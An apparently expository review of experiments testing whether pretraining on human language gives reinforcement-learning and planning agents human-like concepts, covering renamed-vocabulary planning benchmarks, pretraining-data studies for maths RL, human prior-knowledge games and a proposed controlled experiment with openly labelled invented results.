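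Changing the commands hurt performance far more. When synonyms replaced the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell to 12%. Carta and colleagues note that this still beats the untrained model, and infer that learning a word also improves the use of its synonyms. But random commands do as well, so the evidence for this is weak. With French commands, training made the agent worse.

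If the agent had learned to connect situations with the concept of moving forward, a synonym should have worked much better. It seems to have learned to raise the probability of particular strings instead, which Carta and colleagues describe as overfitting to the vocabulary of the actions. The way the policy scores commands may add to the problem, because synonyms can differ in length and frequency. Even so, the agent used its knowledge of English to learn a policy that no longer worked when someone rephrased the commands.

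### Planning with disguised names

Researchers have tested larger language models in a similar way on planning. In Blocksworld, a robot hand has to rearrange blocks into given stacks. The model receives the rules of each action and must write a valid plan. For PlanBench, a collection of planning tests, Valmeekam and colleagues created a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names with unrelated English words. *AlgoPilot* (2026) explains that the model therefore has to work out what each action does from the stated conditions and effects.

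*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the original disguise along with 19 others, one of which renames the actions "tltezi", "jchntg", "deesdu" and "xavirm". In the original, picking up a block looks like this:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Required | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | Province A, planet A, harmony |
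| Result | The hand holds A | Pain A |

A conventional planning program treats the two versions as the same problem, but a language model may not. Misleading words also pose a different challenge from meaningless ones, because "attack" has associations unrelated to lifting a block. *EvoPlan* (2026) reproduces earlier results in which language models that directly wrote plans solved none of the problems disguised with either kind of word.

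The newest models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains. Many of the problems were far larger than those in PlanBench. They then replaced all names of actions, objects and relations with random strings. None of the models received further training on these tasks.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
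|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems, so Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it even without meaningful names. Small differences between the columns are hard to interpret. In the Transport domain, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more problems with random strings than with ordinary names, presumably by chance. It also wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were random, so the number of solved problems understates the effect of renaming.

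Random strings do not remove everything a model has learned about a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the domain from its rules alone, for example identifying a grid with pushable boxes as the puzzle Sokoban, and could then draw on what it had read about that puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition in four of the eight domains and none in the other four. But the model solved seven fewer problems with random strings in each group, so recognition doesn't seem to explain how it coped with them.

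*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with increasing shares of the action and relation names replaced. The model's success rate was 67.5% with ordinary names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all. With only 40 problems, only the overall decline is informative. On the problems it no longer solved, the model's plans contained malformed or impossible actions, so part of the decline might come from difficulty in writing unfamiliar names correctly.

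Meaningful names can also help when they aren't the usual ones. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) tests a language model that writes a program to solve every problem in a domain, using the original names, new meaningful names, or meaningless names. Averaged over seven domains and three runs, the programs solved 76% of the problems with either kind of meaningful name and 35% with meaningless ones. Results varied widely between domains, and on one of them, Spanner, the programs solved nothing with the new meaningful names. But since the average benefit remained with new names, it can't come mainly from remembering the standard version of the puzzle.

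None of these planning tests update the model's weights, so linguistic content is a much better explanation here than it was for the walking robots. For the same reason, the tests can't show whether the advantage of ordinary names would last through training.

### Renaming and current trained agents

To find that out, researchers would need to test an agent with both ordinary and disguised names, before and after reinforcement learning. Few published experiments report all four results, and Carta and colleagues' agent is still the clearest example. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question.

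*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to translate planning tasks into a form that a planning program can solve. It reports a large gain on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names in the task, and reasonably concludes that the trained system does not simply rely on familiar names. Showing that meaning contributed nothing would also require measuring the gain with ordinary names, which could be even larger.

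*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) builds renaming into training. It replaces the names of actions, relations and objects with arbitrary symbols, problem by problem, and makes this more frequent as training goes on. The $i$-th of $N$ training examples receives symbols with probability

$$p(i) = \frac{i-1}{N-1}$$

so the first example keeps its names, about half of those around the midpoint lose them, and the last is certain to lose them. If the symbols differ from one problem to the next, the model can't relearn what each one stands for, as GPT-2 could in the simulated house. It has to read the rules every time. A model trained like this might depend less on names because its training discouraged it from using them, so its robustness would not show what an ordinary agent relies on.

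*RAGEN* (2025) trains language-model agents on Sokoban and then tests them on grids that use letters such as W, G and C instead of the usual symbols for walls, boxes and other objects. This tests whether the policy depends on the symbols used in training. It is a weaker test of word meaning, because a hash sign that stands for a wall has little everyday meaning to remove.

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposes a model of how an environment works and revises it after seeing recorded trajectories. Less informative names for environments and objects lowered performance across the environments tested, so this feedback did not fully make up for the information lost from the names. However, the trajectories guided the language model's proposals and were not used to retrain a policy.

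Another approach is to train an agent in a world whose facts are useless elsewhere. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses simple rules to generate fictional worlds, trains language models to search for answers in them, and finds that the agents also become better at searching for real information. Facts about invented people or places can't explain this improvement. The agents more likely learned a procedure, such as when to search again. The Qwen models, for example, learned to search more on harder questions. But the agents could already read before this training, so the result does not show that the procedure would work without linguistic content.

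### Choosing the pretraining data first

Researchers can also control what text a language model is trained on before reinforcement learning. The clearest studies use maths problems, where the model writes a solution and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. There is no environment to explore, but the model still has to produce a rewarded answer before it can learn from one.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisably different formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solutions are written as code, while OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on school-level word problems and tracked which format the models used.

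The models quickly began using one format from pretraining and mostly stopped using the others. With all three datasets in the mixture, the smaller model switched almost completely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass over the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. After training, it was more likely to be right on a single attempt but slightly less likely to produce at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

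Models usually settled on the format in which they were already most accurate, but not always. One model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with similar shares but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was lower. The larger models tended to settle on ordinary language.

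A change of format can raise accuracy even if the model gets no better at solving problems. If a share $q_f$ of answers uses format $f$, and a fraction $c_f$ of those answers is correct, the overall accuracy is

$$C = \sum_f q_f c_f$$

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time in the TinyGSM format, 10% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and never in any other format. With the starting shares above, its accuracy is 0.28 × 30% + 0.62 × 10%, or about 15%. Using only the TinyGSM format would double that to 30%. In the experiments, models also improved within a format. But a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone became more consistent even in its choice of quotation marks, which has nothing to do with understanding the problem.

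In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of more relevant data and a larger model. They started with a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality maths. They then trained a second model of the same size with ten billion additional tokens, mostly maths and reasoning, and a third model with four billion parameters on the original data.

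On competition problems, the larger model was better before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more from it than the original model. The model with additional maths data gained substantially more. Targeted data therefore increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than size did. Since the researchers added the maths data without removing anything, this model was also trained on 20% more text. Adding ten billion tokens of unrelated text to another model's training data would show how much of the difference came from the maths content.

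The results also fit the idea that reinforcement learning needs some success to build on. Models that were more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better after it. Even after only four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school-level problems from about 2% to about 18%. The second figure overstates the typical result. A companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the researchers reported the best of four seeds for the earliest models and that some seeds did not improve at all.

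### Meaning, procedure and format in the same text

Both studies show that pretraining data affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, but not which aspect of the data matters. For example, to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling four trays with six rolls each and selling nine, a model has to understand that selling rolls leaves fewer of them, multiply before it subtracts, and put the answer, 15, where the checking program will find it. A page of worked solutions can teach all three, so leaving it out of the pretraining data doesn't show which one matters.

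The multiplication and the order of steps are procedures that a model could reuse on problems about anything. Procedural pretraining has already shown that models can learn some useful operations from data with no subject matter. A better test would therefore change the additional maths text instead of leaving it out:

| Change to the additional text | Word meaning | Procedure | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
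| Consistently swap everyday words such as "sell" and "baker" | Mostly removed | Kept | Kept |
| Shuffle the steps within each solution | Kept | Damaged | Mostly kept |
| Rewrite the solutions in a layout that the checker does not accept | Kept | Kept | Removed |

The rest of the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning problems would stay in normal English. If the model still gained as much from reinforcement learning after the everyday words were swapped, the additional text would have helped mainly through procedures or format. A much smaller gain would suggest that the words' meaning mattered, provided the model could predict the altered text about as well as the original. Otherwise, the model might have learned less because the altered text was harder to predict.

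## What the experiments imply about human concepts in agents

Whether agents built on language models adopt human concepts depends on how they generalise. If training on human language gives an agent human-like inductive biases, the agent should tend to follow the rule that people would follow when several rules fit its experience equally well. A high score can't establish that it has these biases, because an agent can succeed in ways no person would. The experiments on robots and household chores give good reason to doubt that human concepts raised those agents' scores, but hardly any of them measured how human-like the agents were.

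Papers differ on how far training on text can give a model human-like concepts and biases. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats language models' need for enormous amounts of data as evidence that they lack human-like biases, but also argues that pretraining can provide some, such as a tendency to combine familiar parts in new ways. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes language as a "vast reservoir of human concepts". However, it found an ordinary language model ineffective at inductive reasoning on its own, and tuned a small added network on human judgements to get human-like guesses.

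### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept its rules and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

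| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

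The version with plain blocks is the closest to a vocabulary permutation, because each kind of object keeps a consistent look that no longer reveals what it is. People took more than twice as long to finish it as the original game. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door there, but only 42 of the 120 players did so with plain blocks.

In a smaller version of the game, a reinforcement learning agent that started from scratch needed about the same number of steps with or without these cues. The exception was visual similarity, whose removal nearly doubled the number of steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patches alike. (The averages include only successful runs, so they could hide some failures.) The slowdown after masking is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a player relied on prior knowledge.

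Prior knowledge can also lower the score. In another small game, a robot shares the screen with a princess, and rewards are hidden in the empty space. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applies the masking idea to an agent assisted by a vision-language model. The model scores recorded frames, and the scores determine which experiences the agent trains on most. The researchers altered only the frames that this model received, for example by drawing keys as lava. The agent then learned less well, although its own view of the game had not changed. Human associations evidently helped the agent through the model that scored its training data, not through its policy.

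### Boards that people find natural

Telling a human-like bias apart from plain skill requires two sets of tasks, one that suits people and one that doesn't. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) built such a pair from a game about uncovering tiles. On some boards, the red tiles followed a rule, such as symmetry. The other boards came from a neural network that imitated the statistics of the first set without applying the rule. People did better on the boards with rules, while agents of four different designs did better on the imitations, a difference that an agent's total score would not reveal.

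The most direct support for the claim about language comes from Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*. They worked with boards of 16 tiles, each red or white, and first collected boards that people find natural. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose its colour so that the board would follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the result with a different tile covered. Each answer is in effect a draw from

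$$P(x_i \mid \text{all the other tiles})$$

where $x_i$ is the colour of tile $i$. If everyone draws from the same probabilities, boards eventually turn up as often as people expect them to. On a board of two tiles, for example, if people choose a matching colour 80% of the time, 80% of the boards will end up with matching tiles. The experiment used 272 participants and 100 such chains, and the researchers kept the 500 most frequent boards. A small network that had learned to fill in missing tiles on these boards then generated the machine boards for comparison.

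In the game itself, the agent starts with one red tile and has to uncover the rest while uncovering as few white ones as possible. Its score is

$$z = \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $w$ is the number of white tiles it uncovered, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for a simple strategy that picks random neighbours of red tiles. An agent that uncovers three white tiles where the strategy averages five, with a standard deviation of two, scores −1. Lower is better.

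All agents learned by reinforcement learning on human boards alone. Some also had to predict a vector $\psi$ that described the hidden board, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + c\,L_{\text{task}}(\hat\psi, \psi)$$

where $\hat\psi$ is the agent's prediction, $L_{\text{task}}$ is its mean squared error and $c$ sets how much the prediction counts. In one condition, the vector came from descriptions that people had written, encoded by a pretrained text model. In another, the same text model encoded lists of the row and column of every red tile. Two further conditions used vectors from DreamCoder, a system that writes small programs for drawing the boards. One version of DreamCoder could save useful pieces of program, such as one that draws a U shape, and use them again.

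| What the agent also predicted | Boards it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine (p < 0.0001) |
| The board itself, tile by tile | No clear difference (p = 0.25) |
| Lists of coordinates | Machine (p = 0.0016) |
| People's descriptions | Human (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs without reusable pieces | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with reusable pieces | Human (p < 0.0001) |

People also did better on the human boards. The agent that predicted people's descriptions did better on human boards and worse on machine boards than the agent that predicted nothing extra (p = 0.021). This is good evidence of a change in bias, because a generic benefit should have helped on both. However, the evidence for the drop on machine boards is only moderate, and the two agents used different training settings.

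The comparison with lists of coordinates is more informative. The lists specify the board completely and pass through the same text model, yet they did not make the agent more human-like. Kumar and colleagues conclude that abstraction matters, because people describe lines, shapes and letters, while the lists name single tiles. The text model may also encode long lists of numbers poorly. Pairing each board with another board's description would have been a useful additional control.

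Programs with reusable pieces had a similar effect without any English, so language is not the only possible source of a human-like bias. Human preferences could still have entered through the boards, which people had produced. The two kinds of program may also differ less than they seem to, because a p-value of 0.11 for one agent and a tiny one for another does not establish a difference between the agents.

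These agents learned from descriptions of the kind of board they had to play, and none started from a language model's weights. The experiment therefore shows that human descriptions of a task can make an agent more human-like at that task, but not that general pretraining on web text would do the same.

### The sceptical argument

The experiments with renamed words and synthetic data suggest an argument against imported concepts:

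1. Pretraining on text improves an agent's score.
2. The improvement remains when the words in the task lose their meaning, or when the pretraining data was never language.
3. An improvement that depended on human concepts would not remain.
4. So the improvement is no evidence that the agent has taken over human concepts.

This works for the tasks that researchers have tested properly. IID pretraining helped the small walking-robot policies at least as much as Wikipedia did. In the simulated house, a permuted vocabulary made no measurable difference with 20,000 demonstrations. Step 3 is almost certain for the robots and less so for the house, where fine-tuning could have reconnected the new labels with what GPT-2 knew about forks and fridges. But the conclusion needs only a weaker premise, namely that a generic benefit would have produced the gain anyway. Let $C$ mean that the agent has taken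 over human concepts and $G$ that pretraining raised its score. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid G)}{P(\text{not } C \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid C)}{P(G \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

If a gain is 90% likely whether or not the agent has human concepts, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the agent has human concepts should still think so after hearing about the gain.

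The argument does not extend to every agent. Step 2 is untested for the larger network in LaMo. It fails for many of the language models that plan without further training, since they solved fewer problems when the names were meaningless.

### What does not follow

A fraction of 1 in the formula leaves the odds unchanged, so sceptics would go too far if they treated the gain as evidence against human concepts, just as it is not evidence for them.

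In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, knowing about keys more than halved the time people needed to finish the game on their first attempt. People could still finish when plain blocks replaced the game's objects, and with enough practice they would presumably have played that version about as fast as the original. An experimenter who looked only at their final performance might therefore follow the sceptical argument and conclude that knowing about keys had never helped them.

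An agent, too, may benefit from human concepts early in training but lose that advantage with more data, much as the agent with "turn left" and "turn right" swapped did worse only at the beginning. The early advantage could still matter a great deal when mistakes during training do damage, such as when a robot breaks dishes.

A network can also contain concepts that its task doesn't require. A policy initialized from GPT-2 may still contain much of what GPT-2 learned about kitchens. A task like hopping on one leg would never reveal that knowledge, and only a different task, such as finding milk in a kitchen, could.

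An agent may generalise as people do without scoring higher, and may even score lower because of it. The tile agent trained with people's descriptions got worse on machine-generated boards. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* tests a comparison method, POMDP Coder, which earned more reward in some environments after the researchers removed the meaningful names. This may be noise, but the researchers suggest that the names could have been misleading. If so, the lower reward with names was a sign that the language model was using their meaning.

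*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* warns that a language model's biases may influence the policy, and calls for further study before anyone uses such agents in sensitive settings. A good place to start would be the paper's simulated house, where one test set puts objects in random places, so that apples may be in the dishwasher. An agent that expects apples to be where people keep them would lose time there. The published renaming results cover only new combinations of goals, and success rates alone would not show whether an agent has such expectations. Recording where each agent looks first, with English and with permuted text, would be more useful. Agents could also learn the usual locations from the demonstrations, which come from houses with sensible layouts, so the test should concentrate on objects that rarely appear in the demonstrations.

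### Studies that measure both

Researchers have recently begun to examine scores and behaviour together. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 12 small video games that 32 people had played in a brain scanner. The games identify objects only by colour, so players have to discover the rules themselves. The models reasoned in text, and their weights did not change.

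The researchers measured human-likeness by comparing how many steps people and models took to win each level for the first time. They reported the distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28, but was not among the three models that solved the most levels. DeepSeek V4-Flash solved the second most levels of any model, 59% compared with 75% for people, but its step counts were the least human-like, at 0.65. A reinforcement learning agent that learned each level from scratch was much further from people, at 3.07.

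However, people and models can behave differently even when their times are similar. After their first win on a level, people typically needed 32 steps to win again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The models needed more steps mainly because some of them repeated the exact route of their first win, including its detours.

Botos and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict the players' brain activity. The trained network they checked in most detail predicted it more than six times as well as the same design with random weights, so training mattered. This doesn't show that human text made the difference, because the models had also received other training, such as reinforcement learning, and the researchers could not control the training data. The prompt also described how such games usually work. In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents that relied on a language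 model alone never solved more than one level per game, while the typical person solved nine of ten games. Botos and colleagues attribute such failures to older models and simpler prompting. Even if that is correct, training on a great deal of human text was not enough to make those agents learn like people.

Other studies support measuring human-likeness separately from performance. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares judgements of 121 games. Instructions could bring OpenAI's o3 close to the mathematically optimal answers, but getting GPT-5 to judge like a human novice was harder. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) uses data from 29,493 human players and finds that making the models' choices more random improved their scores moderately but left them far from human behaviour. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like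 Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds that no single benchmark fully accounted for how closely a model's concepts matched human ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares agents with 21 to 30 people on each game, using both scores and recorded behaviour. Comparing finished models this way can show that one behaves like a person, but not that human language caused the resemblance.

### An experiment that could test the claim

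A proper test would vary the pretraining data and measure both reward and human-like generalisation. Researchers would take four networks of the same design, leave one without pretraining, and pretrain the other three on ordinary English, permuted English, and procedural sequences such as nested brackets, respectively. All four would then learn the same task with instructions in ordinary English.

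In the permuted condition, the network has to pretrain on text with permuted words and then do the task with ordinary words. If it was given the same permuted words in both, it would learn the same things as a network given English in both, because word labels are arbitrary.

Suppose an agent has to tidy a simulated house. It reads a description such as "a red mug", finds the object and puts it in one of two boxes. In training, everything people drink from is red and belongs in the left box, while every tool is blue and belongs in the right one, so the agent can succeed by sorting by use or by colour. The test then introduces blue goblets and red chisels, whose names never appeared in training. People have to do the task too, because it isn't obvious which rule they would follow. Assume most of them sort by use.

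For half of the test objects, chosen at random, the reward follows use, and for the other half it follows colour. The agent gets no feedback during the test. If it sorts a share $p$ of the objects by use, its expected success rate is

$$\frac{p}{2} + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. A human-like bias can't raise or lower the test score, so the experiment measures the two things separately. Here are some invented results, in percent:

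| Pretraining | Training tasks completed, early | Training tasks completed, late | Test objects sorted as most people sort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 12 |
| Procedural sequences | 44 | 95 | 13 |
| Permuted English | 45 | 95 | 14 |
| English | 60 | 95 | 72 |

The late scores show that the 15-point gain from pretraining does not depend on meaning, but the early scores show that familiar words helped for a while. The last column shows a large human-like bias that only the network with ordinary English acquired. Neither its late score nor its test score reveals this bias.

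Other results would lead to different conclusions. If the network with ordinary English also sorted only 14% of the test objects as people do, it would have brought no human-like bias to this task, however quickly it learned. If it sorted objects as people do early in training but not later, fine-tuning probably overrode the bias. If the network with permuted English also reached 72%, the descriptions must have revealed what the objects were for, since that network had no other way to know that a goblet is for drinking.

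A more demanding version would swap just a few words, such as "goblet" and "chisel", throughout the pretraining text. If the agent relies on what it learned from the text, it should put the goblet with the tools. Damage to sequence structure could make an agent worse in general but would be unlikely to cause this particular mistake.

Each kind of pretraining would need its own tuned learning rate and several pretrained networks. Most researchers can't afford to pretrain the largest models again, so they would have to rename the words in the task instead. The choice of new labels matters, because an agent that can't keep track of them may stop behaving like a person for reasons that have nothing to do with its concepts. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested three kinds of label on Claude Opus in a game about discovering tools. Single letters worked best. Pronounceable nonsense such as "skond" led the model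 to invent rules that didn't exist, and random strings made it lose track of what it was holding.
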